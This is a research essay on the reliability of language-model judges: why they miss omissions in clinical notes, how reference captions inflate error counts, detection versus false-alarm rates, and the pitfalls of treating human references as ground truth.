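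Fox and colleagues' main measure compares each flawed note with its clean twin. The judge scores each note separately. A pair counts as 1 if the flawed note gets the lower score, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise, and these values are averaged over all pairs. Guessing at random would give 0.5 on average. One judge gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585. In real use there is no clean twin, so the paired measure shows only whether the judge's scores respond to the error. They also report how often each judge flags a flawed note by itself and how often it flags a clean one.

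They built eight judges from one GPT model, used without reasoning, by varying three things. Each judge checked either only that the transcript supports the note, or also that nothing important is missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it did this either once or eight times with the answers combined.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Pairs, added or altered content | Pairs, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
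|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
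| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of them had no instruction to look for omissions, so their omission scores near 0.5 are expected. But the gap is nearly as wide for the four that had to check for completeness, which scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

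None of the eight is useful for finding omissions in single notes. The two that flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission also flagged about a third of the clean notes. A Gemini model did better with the same prompts. Its completeness judge flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the clean ones, but in paired comparisons it still scored 0.95 or more on added and altered content and 0.68 or less on omissions. How well a judge detects omissions therefore depends on the model, but both models were worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content.

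### Remedies that failed

Telling the judge to look for omissions makes it flag more notes, including clean ones, as the table shows. For the judge that answers yes or no once, adding completeness to the instructions raised the share of notes with an omission that it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, and the share of clean notes from 8.9% to 31.8%. Fox and colleagues repeated the comparison on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts that contains no omissions and in which physicians have labelled wrong statements. Adding "AND complete" and a clause about omissions to the prompt raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and of correct texts from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge became stricter in general but no better at telling flawed texts from correct ones.

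Other changes did little more. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no made the judge flag fewer notes of every kind. Asking eight times and combining the answers raised the paired result on omissions by 0.036 on average. One change of wording did help. Fox and colleagues took a judge that their company already used, whose prompt said that omissions are not errors, and replaced that line with an instruction to report them. Compared with deleting the line, this raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the share of clean notes flagged stayed at 12.1%. The judge's paired result on omissions was still only 0.556.

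They also used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts by trial and error, to search for a better prompt. One of the winning prompts gained 5.2 points on the paired measure on the notes used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on notes kept out of the search. However, the search tested prompts on a judge that could not reason at length, which turned out to matter.

### Listing the facts and checking each

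Two methods found a useful share of the omissions. In both, the judge lists the facts in the transcript before checking the note for them.

One method is a sequence of separate model calls. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation. Another call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by how much omitting them would matter. The judge then marks each fact as present in the note or absent, and the method flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones, and it names the missing fact. The rule about critical facts matters a great deal, because a threshold on the average share of facts covered hardly separates the two groups. That average was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

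The other method, from an early GEPA search, is a single prompt that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. It works only when the judge has room to reason. Flagging every note that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. The prompt costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the sequence of calls, but it returns only a score.

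Both methods improve on the eight simple judges but still miss most omissions. They almost never flag an omitted fact that the note restates elsewhere, and it is debatable whether a judge should. Without the 57 notes that restate the fact, the detection rates would be about 31% and 44%.

Fox and colleagues recommend evaluation tools that they built at Composo, a company that sells such tools, and they designed the sequence of calls themselves. They have released the benchmark, the judgements on it and the prompts, so others can check the results. They chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, then applied the rules to a larger set that included the notes they had used to choose them.

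Results on real notes were weaker. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission confirmed by a review panel. The sequence of calls flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the notes in which the panel had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of these groups, respectively. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, while the best of the eight simple judges caught 29.9% at 9.8%. This improvement was much smaller than the one on the constructed notes. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed.

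### The list and the verdicts

Both methods give the judge a list and make it go through the list item by item. Fox and colleagues tested these two changes separately on 151 pairs of notes that they had held back from the prompt searches. The simple judge, asked for one score covering support and completeness, had a paired result of 0.570 on omissions. Adding a list of about 38 facts to its prompt, while still asking for one score, raised the result to 0.634. A judge that had to return "present" or "absent" for every fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for 0.064 of the total gain of 0.216, or about 30%, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

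The split is approximate because the figure with the list comes from a single run, and three runs of the simple judge without the list ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The judge that gave separate verdicts also used a slightly different list. The direction still agrees with AbsenceBench, where models were given the entire original and overlooked many of the missing lines. Putting a fact in the prompt raises p, but only requiring an answer about that fact brings p close to 1.

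More reasoning can partly substitute for the list. A large reasoning budget raised the simple prompt's score from 0.570 to 0.670, and adding the list raised it to 0.699. The single prompt that takes an inventory scored 0.669 on the same pairs, no better than the simple prompt with the same budget. Its higher detection rate may therefore come less from detecting omissions better than from giving nearly every clean note exactly 10, which makes the flagging rule possible. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the simple prompt would also score clean notes this way.

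The length of the list also matters, since a longer list can improve the detection of omissions but can also lead a judge to flag clean notes. A judge that wrote a checklist of about 25 items per consultation scored 0.647 on omissions in the main test set. Another judge, which extracted about 62 facts, scored 0.817 when measured by the share of facts that the note covered. But many of those facts were ones no doctor would write down, and under its normal rule that judge flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

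Conversely, a judge that checks only a list of facts from the transcript should be poor at finding inventions, because the list contains none. Fox and colleagues found this weakness in their own sequence of calls, which scored 0.661 on added or altered content when they measured it by coverage, below all eight simple judges. Coverage can reveal an altered fact, because the correct version is then missing from the note, but a pure addition leaves coverage unchanged. They recommend also running a separate judge for false statements.

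For captions, this suggests that just adding a human caption to the judge's prompt may bring only part of the possible benefit. The reference-anchored prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* goes further by requiring the judge to sort the differences between the two captions one by one.

### Physicians, circularity and images

In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors. This counts against any claim that omissions are always harder to find, though it is weak evidence about clinical notes because the task and texts were different. The four steps above should apply to people too, but they require only that the list come from somewhere, so the result is compatible with them. Physicians know from years of practice what a message about a new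 drug should mention, so they bring a list to the task. They also missed most of the factual errors, which were on the page, so p was evidently well below 1 for those as well.

The remedy also resembles the way the benchmark was made. Fox and colleagues created omissions by listing a transcript's facts and deleting one from the note, so a judge that lists the transcript's facts has an advantage, and the same model did the listing both times. They answer that the judge with 62 facts, which used different prompts and a different model to extract them, did as well as their own method on the held-back pairs. They also report that their extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. These results make it unlikely that the finding depends on how one model extracts facts, but they don't show that a clinician would object to the deleted facts being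 missing. A physician who didn't know which judge had said what sided with their method over the best simple judge in all ten disagreements reviewed, but the physician was one of the authors. The real notes offer somewhat better support. The sequence of calls flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it named the same fact as the panel, although a rough comparison of wording decided what counted as the same.

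Finally, a model can list the facts in a transcript by going through it sentence by sentence, but a judge's list of what a photograph contains depends on what the judge notices and can recognise. The judge's own list is therefore probably worse for images than for transcripts, which would make a human caption more useful. Checking is also harder with images, because the judge has to look at the image again instead of finding a quotation. The clinical results are good evidence that a judge needs a list and should give an answer for each item on it, but they don't show how many omissions a judge of captions would find with its own list, or how much a human caption would add.

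### Why a reference also raises the hallucination count

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* also reported more hallucinations when it had the reference. The argument so far gives no reason to expect this, because the candidate already contains every hallucination. At least three hypotheses could explain the result, and more than one may be true.

The reference may help the judge find the claims that are false. It does this most clearly when the two captions contradict each other, but a reference that contradicts nothing can still narrow the search. In the market stall example, two of the candidate's nine claims are false. The reference confirms five, leaving four to examine, including the two false ones. If this explanation is right, the reference raises p, and the clinical results suggest that requiring a separate verdict on every claim would raise it too. A judge that actually gave those verdicts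 should then gain little from the reference.

Alternatively, the reference may help the judge recognise what is in the image. If a reference caption identifies a dark shape under a table as a bag, a judge that could not make out the shape may recognise it and reject a claim that it is a dog. This would raise v, and the benefit should be largest for small or blurred objects and for judges that are weak at visual recognition. It should also persist when the judge must give a verdict on every claim.

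The reference may also cause false alarms. The judge may follow the reference where it is wrong, or mark a true detail as a hallucination because the reference does not mention it. The expert audit in *ClaimDiff-RL* suggests that false alarms do not account for the whole rise in errors found, but it covered only the judgements made with a reference.

An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by collecting the hallucinations that a judge reports only when it has the reference. People would first check each claim against the image and count the true ones as false alarms. The experimenter would then show the judge the image again, without the reference, and ask about each remaining claim separately. If the judge now rejected a claim, it could already see the error, and the reference had only drawn its attention to it. If the judge accepted the claim, the reference had supplied information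 that the judge could not get from the image.

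## Whether finding more errors means judging better

A judge that reports more errors may be detecting more of them, or it may just have a lower threshold for reporting them. The higher counts in *ClaimDiff-RL* could reflect either, since the expert audit covered only judgements made with the reference.

### Detection and false alarms

Suppose a judge has N claims to check, and E of them are errors. It reports each real error with probability s, the detection rate, and each correct claim with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Then:

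expected reports = s·E + f·(N − E)

For hallucinations, s·E is the sum of pᵢ × vᵢ from the previous section, and f·(N − E) adds the false alarms that the sum left out. For omissions, N is the number of facts on the judge's list, and E is how many of them the candidate actually omits. A longer list can therefore raise the count even if s and f stay the same.

Take a caption with 30 claims, two of them false, and three possible judges:

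| Judge | s | f | Real errors reported | False alarms | All reports | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.76 | 68% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.40 | 3.20 | 56% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 38% |

Judge B finds 50% more real errors than judge A, but a smaller share of the errors it reports are real. Judge C finds no more real errors than judge A and reports more false ones, yet the total number of errors it reports is almost the same as judge B's.

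The count depends much more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate s, because the caption has 28 true claims and only two false ones. Raising f by one percentage point adds as many reported errors as raising s by 14 points. If judge A detected every false claim and kept its false-alarm rate, its count would rise only to 2.56. Better captions have fewer false claims, so the count depends even more on f.

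If s and f are known, the count can be corrected. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relation in terms of shares and solves it for the true share of positive cases. In terms of counts, the solution is:

E = (reports − f·N) ÷ (s − f)

This gives two errors for all three judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction because raw totals from an imperfect judge are biased. The correction works for averages over many captions, but it doesn't identify which reported errors are real. Researchers also have to measure s and f separately with and without the reference, since the reference may change both.

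### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell errors from correct claims from the readiness to report them. It assumes that the judge has some amount of evidence against each claim and reports the claim when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far the evidence against real errors typically exceeds the evidence against correct claims. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a judge with a high criterion is reluctant to complain. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas, here with s and f as the two rates:

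d′ = z(s) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(s) + z(f))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. Judge A has a d′ of 2.31 and a criterion of 0.90. Judge B has a d′ of 2.93 and a criterion of 0.18. Its higher d′ means it is better at telling errors from correct claims, and its lower criterion means it flags claims more readily. If judge A had reached 90% detection only by lowering its threshold, its false-alarm rate would have been about 15%. It would then have reported about 6.1 errors per caption, and only 30% of them would have been real.

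Changes to a prompt often move the criterion much more than the sensitivity (d′). In *Represented but misread* (2026), adding a sentence about the base rate (how common one kind of case is) shifted language models' criterion by 0.42 on average and d′ by 0.13. Changing the order of the answer options shifted them by 0.78 and 0.16. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction. The "AND complete" prompt that Fox and colleagues tested fits this pattern. When they set both it and the original prompt to a false-alarm rate of 10%, the two detected the same share of errors.

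### A reference summary beside the article

The clearest evidence that a reference can make a judge report errors too readily comes from news summaries. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied the material given to a judge and kept the model and the rest of the prompt the same. It used 310 machine-written summaries from FRANK, a collection in which people have labelled individual sentences for factual accuracy. The summaries had 320 sentences with errors and 312 without. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each summary alone, with the news article, with a human-written summary of the same article, and with both.

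| Shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | All sentences flagged (approx.) | Share of flags that were right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 547 | 54.4% | 0.63 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 570 | 53.5% | 0.65 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 365 | 73.9% | 1.52 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 515 | 57.9% | 0.97 |

(The totals, the d′ values and the 95% follow from the published rates.)

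When the judge already had the article, adding the reference raised the share of errors found from 84% to 93%, but it also raised the share of correct sentences flagged from 31% to 70%. The judge flagged about 150 more sentences, and only about 28 of them contained an error. It had become worse at telling wrong sentences from right ones, though somebody who saw only the totals might have taken the 41% rise in reported errors for a large improvement. Across all four conditions, the more sentences the judge flagged, the smaller the share of its flags that were right.

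Kumar and colleagues found that the judge did no better with only the reference than with only the summary under review. They measured its performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors found and the share of correct sentences not flagged, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.552 with only the reference and 0.565 with only the summary, a difference that could be due to chance.

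Their explanation is that a human summary is one of many acceptable ones. If a summary includes a true fact that the reference leaves out, the judge finds no support for it and reports an error. The apron and the scales in the market stall example could cause the same mistake. But this doesn't explain why the judge kept making the mistake when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, so the judge relied mainly on the reference. They describe this as an interpretation, not something they measured.

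The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* had instructions to check each extra detail against the image, which should reduce the problem. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether such an instruction would have prevented the false alarms on FRANK, so their result doesn't show that every judge with a source and a reference will raise false alarms.

### Matching complaints to sentences

The judge wrote its complaints in free text, so the researchers had to determine which labelled sentences it had flagged. For the results above, they used a small language model to check whether a complaint identified a given sentence. They also tried a stricter rule, which required the judge's quotations to overlap with the sentence.

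The method of counting found errors can reverse a result. Kumar and colleagues ran another experiment on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied passages and in which people marked the errors. Giving the judge the passages raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91% under the matching model, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under the quotation rule. The quotation rule credits a judge for quoting a lot of text, even if its complaint misses the actual error.

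No person read the matching decisions, but the researchers ran two automatic checks. When they paired complaints with errors from unrelated summaries, the matching model accepted none of 298 pairs from FRANK. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the matching on real pairs. It accepted 75% of the pairs from judgements made without the article and 72% of those made with it, compared with 96% and 91% for the original matcher. The original matcher was therefore lenient, but about equally so in both conditions. Neither check covered the judgements made with a reference, which matter most here.

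The false-alarm rates are also higher than a single reading would give, because the judge read each summary three times and a sentence counted as flagged if any reading flagged it. If the readings were independent, a judge that flagged a third of the correct sentences each time would flag 70% of them overall. Readings by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the rate for a single reading was probably between a third and 70%.

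Two more runs of both reference conditions gave balanced accuracies within 0.01 of the originals, so the result is at least repeatable. But all the runs used the same collection of summaries and the same judge, so we don't yet know whether a reference would affect other judges, or judges of captions, in the same way.

### An unrelated source

A further control on RAGTruth shows that a judge can find more errors without judging better. Kumar and colleagues replaced the correct passages with passages that belonged to another text of the same kind and length. These were useless for finding the errors, yet the judge found 76% of them, compared with 61% with no passages, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free text. With the correct passages, it found 92% of the errors and made 7.5 false alarms per error-free text.

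The judge apparently reported more errors because the text didn't match the passages, and some of the extra reports happened to identify real errors. A human caption could also increase the count just by differing from the candidate. Giving the judge a human caption of a different image could test this. If the count rose about as much as with the right caption, the extra reports would be poor evidence that the judge was using the caption's information.

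### Questions with one right answer

References did help when each question had only one correct answer. Kumar and colleagues used 500 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers from HaluEval, a collection of questions with background information. The answers were already labeled, so the researchers didn't need the matching model.

The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also had the background information, and 0.919 when it had a reference answer instead of the background. With the reference, it found 88% of the wrong answers and flagged 4% of the correct ones. With the background information, it found 85% of the wrong answers and flagged 15% of the correct ones. The reference therefore brought a clear improvement on both measures, but part of it is automatic, since a correct answer will repeat the reference and is easy to accept.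 For this reason, Kumar and colleagues consider the smaller gain in detection the fairer comparison.

They conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many acceptable texts. Image captions involve both cases. The number of chairs in a photograph has one right answer, so a contradiction about it resembles a HaluEval question. But a caption writer can reasonably choose which details to mention, so an extra detail resembles an extra sentence in a summary. References might therefore help a judge with contradictions and mislead it about extra details. *ClaimDiff-RL* could have tested this, because its judge labels the two separately, but the published hallucination counts combine them.

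### Telling the judge how many errors to expect

A prompt can also change how many errors a model lists without adding any information about the text. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven known grammatical errors. One prompt asked whether the text had errors. Others stated that it had a specific number of errors, which was either the true number, two more or two fewer.

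Raising the stated number of errors by four, from N − 2 to N + 2, increased the number reported by 3.3 to 3.7 for the four GPT and Claude models. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 and 0.2 more. They also reported too few errors under every prompt, so the increase may be small because they tend to produce short lists, not because they are less suggestible.

Some of the added errors were invented. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only the word "theirselves" when the prompt included no number. When it was told there were six, it listed that word again and five nonexistent errors, four of them about spaces before punctuation marks. Giving a number could also reduce the errors reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors in another passage with four, but only two when it was told there were two.

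Yang also asked the models to write out corrected versions of 83 passages. Telling the models the true number of errors raised an F1 score for their counts by 0.22 on average, but a score for their corrections rose by only 0.04. The F1 score compares only totals, so a model could do well by repeating the number in the prompt. Any evaluation that treats a correct count as proof that a model found the right errors has the same problem.

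The errors in Yang's test were grammatical, and Yang could not tell whether the models were anchoring on the stated number, copying it or following what looked like an instruction. Neither prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* states a number, so this effect cannot directly explain its counts. But asking a model to list the differences between two captions does suggest that there are some. Yang tested a hint of about that strength by telling the models only that the text contained errors. This added about 0.6 reported errors for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with no clear effect on the other four models.

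### What a higher count can show

If the captions, model and instructions stay the same, a clear rise in the count shows that the reference changed the judge's behaviour. It doesn't show whether the judge got better, because many combinations of s and f produce the same total. A higher count also doesn't prove that there were false alarms unless the number of real errors is known. For example, if a caption is known to have two errors and the judge reports five, at least three reports must be wrong or repeated.

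Even when both rates are known, which judge is better depends on how its reports are used. Compared with judge A, judge B finds 0.6 more real errors per caption and makes 0.84 more false alarms. A person who checks every report may accept that trade. But if a model automatically revises its text in response to the reports, false alarms can damage correct work. Kumar and colleagues measured this on tasks with requirements that a program could check, using a judge that saw the responses but not the instructions. After the models acted on the judge's reports, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them any reports raised it from 84% to 87%. The reports led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that they had already met, 185 of which the judge had wrongly flagged.

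### Measuring both rates

A researcher can measure how well a judge detects errors by taking captions that people have checked, adding a false claim to one copy of each and removing a known fact from another. The judge then assesses every version with and without the reference. Some of the removed facts should also be missing from the reference. Otherwise the test would favour the judge with the reference and hide its failure to notice facts that the human writer also left out.

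The unaltered captions serve as controls for measuring false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this design to test whether judges notice when an answer relies on an outdated clause in a document. It pairs each planted fault with a matched correct answer, counts a catch only if the judge gives the right reason, and subtracts the false-alarm rate on the correct answers from the catch rate. Subtracting f from s in the same way gives 58 points for judge A and 85 for judge B. On FRANK, where a catch did not require the right reason, giving the judge the reference as well as the article lowers the difference from 54 points to 24.

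Control captions can be used to measure false alarms only if they contain no errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges flagged some answers that had avoided a planted falsehood, which looked like false alarms. A human review of 25 such cases found that 22 contained another real error, two were labelling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a definite false alarm. The same thing could easily happen with long captions, so people would need to check every claim in a control caption against the image.

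Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the ones captioning models really make. Auditing the reports from both conditions avoids this problem. Experts would check the shuffled reports against the image without knowing which condition each came from. For omissions, they would also need a common rule about which facts are worth stating.

Imagine 100 captions like the one above, each with 30 claims and two errors. Without the reference, the judge behaves like judge A and makes 176 reports, of which the experts confirm 120. With the reference, it behaves like judge B and makes 320 reports, of which they confirm 180. Even without knowing that the captions contain 200 errors, the experts can conclude that the reference multiplied detection by 1.5 and false alarms by 2.5. Medical researchers make similar comparisons between screening tests. *Comparing the sensitivities of two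 screening tests* describes a way to estimate relative detection and false-positive rates when only people who screen positive receive the definitive test.

This kind of audit gives ratios of rates, but not the rates themselves. It would miss errors that neither run reported, and a judge that missed most errors in both conditions could still appear to improve. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the example of an exercise test for heart disease, where some patients who test positive then have a definitive examination but very few who test negative do. Estimates of detection and false alarms are biased if they use only the examined patients. To avoid this with captions, the experts would also have to check a random sample of the claims the judge accepted and search some of the images for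 omissions it never reported.

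## The reference as ground truth

Checking reported errors against the image takes people and time. Treating a human reference as ground truth and counting any departure from it as an error takes less work, because the judge only has to compare two texts.

This method depends on three premises:

1. The reference is correct: everything it states is true of the source.
2. The reference is complete: it contains every true claim that a candidate might make.
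3. The reference is unique: no equally good description would differ from it.

The judge's verdicts don't all need the same premises:

| What the judge finds | How it counts | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate contradicts the reference | hallucination | the reference is correct |
| The candidate has an extra detail | hallucination | the reference is complete |
| The candidate lacks a fact in the reference | omission | the reference is correct, and every good description would state the fact |

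Completeness is a hard premise to meet, because a judge that rejects every extra detail needs a list of everything true that a candidate might mention. Finding omissions requires only a list of the facts worth stating. Even if the reference for the market stall had contained all twelve facts worth stating, it would have lacked the bag under the table, and the judge would have called a truthful mention of the bag a hallucination. A longer reference lacks fewer true details but includes more that a good caption could leave out, so making the second premise truer tends to make the third less true.

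The market stall reference fails all three premises, and the scores show it:

| | With the reference as ground truth | Against the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 4: apron, scales, hat, bicycle | 2: hat, bicycle |
| Omissions | 3: price sign, boy, dog | 5: price sign, boy, flower stall, church tower, empty crates |

Two of the four details the judge marks as hallucinations are true, and one of the three omissions it marks is a dog that isn't there. The candidate's measured precision is 56% instead of the true 78%. Its measured recall is 63%, close to the true 58% only by luck, because the judge misses three real omissions and adds a false one.

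A flawless caption with all twelve facts would do even worse on hallucinations. The judge would count five (the apron, the scales, the flower stall, the church tower and the empty crates), plus an omission for not mentioning the dog. A word-for-word copy of the reference, including the dog, would get a perfect score.

### Lenient judges

Probably the best reason to accept these risks is that judges are often too generous when they have no reference. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges of open-ended answers in three languages. They first measured what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without one, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. In the most extreme case, adding one reversed 85% of the verdicts. On a subset that people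 had annotated, the changes generally agreed with the human judgements. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before using the judge without them, but they do not claim that judges always need a reference.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) suggests why such judges are unreliable. A judge that can't see the right answer must in effect solve the question itself before it can grade the candidate's answer. If it would have made the same mistake as the candidate, it accepts the mistake. A reference written by the judge itself, one of the options compared in *No Free Labels* (2025), could easily contain the same mistake.

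This doesn't quite explain the leniency, because a judge that solves a question wrongly should also reject correct answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests a simpler cause. In its tests of 12 judge models, ratings without a reference bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

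A judge of captions has an advantage over a judge of exam answers because it can check the image. But in *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) argue that no judge can reliably detect hallucinations from the image alone. They don't trust the usual aids either, such as object detectors and text-recognition software, because these also make mistakes. They therefore give the judge a human-written caption, which they assume is reliable.

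Their method, also called ZINA, uses two vision-language models. One marks the false words in a caption and the other reviews each mark. To test it, they had crowd workers mark hallucinated words in captions from twelve models. Against the workers' marks, ZINA had an F1 score of 45.2 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 29.4 with the image and the reference, and 27.0 with only the reference.

How much a judge gains from the image evidently depends on how the judge works. The image added only 2.4 points to GPT-4o's score, but it added 9.9 points, from 21.9 to 31.8, when GPT-4o worked in two stages as ZINA does. The smaller gain is therefore weak support for judging from text alone. The comparison removed only the image, so it can't show how well GPT-4o would have done with the image and no reference.

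ZINA also treats the reference as something weaker than ground truth. The instructions to the crowd workers mention only the image and the caption, and the workers' marks determine what counts as false. A judge misled by a bad reference would therefore lose points, whereas the scores cannot reveal a reference's errors when the reference determines what counts as false.

### ARGUS

ARGUS, the video benchmark by Rawal and colleagues, treats the human caption as ground truth. It has 500 videos, averaging 26 seconds, and the researchers used it to test 23 captioning models. GPT-4o, the judge, compares each model's caption with the human one and gives every sentence one of three labels. A sentence is entailed if it follows from the human caption, contradictory if it conflicts with it, and undetermined if the human caption neither supports nor contradicts it. Both contradictory and undetermined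 sentences count as hallucinations. ARGUS also applies a small penalty for describing actions in the wrong order. To find omissions, the judge swaps the two captions, and every sentence of the human caption that the model's caption does not entail counts as omitted.

The results are costs from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

hallucination cost = 100 × penalties ÷ largest possible penalties

largest possible penalties = (n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2

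Here n is the number of sentences in the model's caption and d is the number of entailed sentences that describe actions. Suppose a caption has ten sentences, of which three are not entailed and four are entailed and describe actions in the right order. The largest possible penalty is 6 + 0.6, so the cost is 3/6.6, or 45, even though only 30% of the sentences are not entailed. A cost of 41 therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the sentences were hallucinations.

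Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, 41, and an omission cost of about 60. GPT-4o's hallucination cost was about 44, and the worst model's was 80. Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 45, close to GPT-4o's, but an omission cost of 85. Rawal and colleagues suspect that it leaves out anything it has low confidence in.

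ARGUS shows that a fixed reference can keep judging inexpensive and give different judges a shared standard. Judging a video costs about 1.3 cents, or roughly $6 for all 500, based on the token counts and prices that Rawal and colleagues give. When they replaced GPT-4o with four other judge models on a sample of 50 videos, the five judges ranked the captioning models in much the same order, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. These judges agreed far more than the two in *ClaimDiff-RL*, although ranking whole models is easier than ranking single captions.

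### Errors in the reference

Human references can contain many errors. Before building their benchmark, Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. The audit compared each note with its transcript, with instructions not to penalise valid paraphrases. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

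Across all grades, the PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies, and 56% of them were missing facts. The rest came to about nine per note. The largest group among these was outright errors, followed by tentative remarks recorded as certain. In one consultation, "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the note. If an AI scribe correctly recorded the contusion as a possibility, a judge that trusted the reference would mark it as an error.

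The audit compared each note with everything material in the transcript. This is a strict standard because, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, a concise note can properly leave some of that out. The number of false or overconfident statements is therefore more informative than the finding that every note had a discrepancy. The notes were also hard to correct, and 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check after a round of repairs.

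A caption is much shorter than a consultation, and its writer can look at the picture again, so captions may well have fewer errors, but they do have some. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias*, studied 664 images that show no people, with about ten human captions for each. Of these captions, 12.5% mention a person, and 6.5% state that someone is present. If one of those were the reference, a caption that correctly mentioned nobody would be marked as omitting a person.

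The rate is probably higher than for ordinary descriptions. The writers had one sentence to give their "best guess of what might be happening", which encourages them to imagine somebody doing it. In 102 of the images, the researchers' source had also erased the only person, which might leave signs of what that person was doing. With the same prompt, though, 22 open vision-language models mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions. This makes the human errors more harmful than you would expect from their number, because when a reference and a candidate both invent a person, the judge finds that they agree and reports no error.

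### True details that the reference lacks

*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) illustrates the problem of incomplete references with a picture of puppies. Asked how many there are, a model correctly answers that there are four labradoodle puppies. The judge has only a short caption about four puppies on a light blue rug. It gives the answer 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't mention the breed.

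The supplement to *Trust but Verify* gives a real case from an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 was the judge. The only information it had about the image was that it contained a tennis racket and a ball. A model had written that the ball was resting on the racket's strings. GPT-4 labeled this a hallucination because the list of contents didn't mention it, and the rating was again 1 out of 5.

Both references were very short, and a long caption might solve the problem. Prabhu and colleagues tested a similar idea with their benchmark, PROVE. It uses captions averaging 136 words, which people wrote and checked in three stages. A language model splits each caption into short facts, about 41 per image, and does the same with the answer being judged. The answer's truthfulness is the share of its facts that match the caption or, according to a separate vision model, the image.

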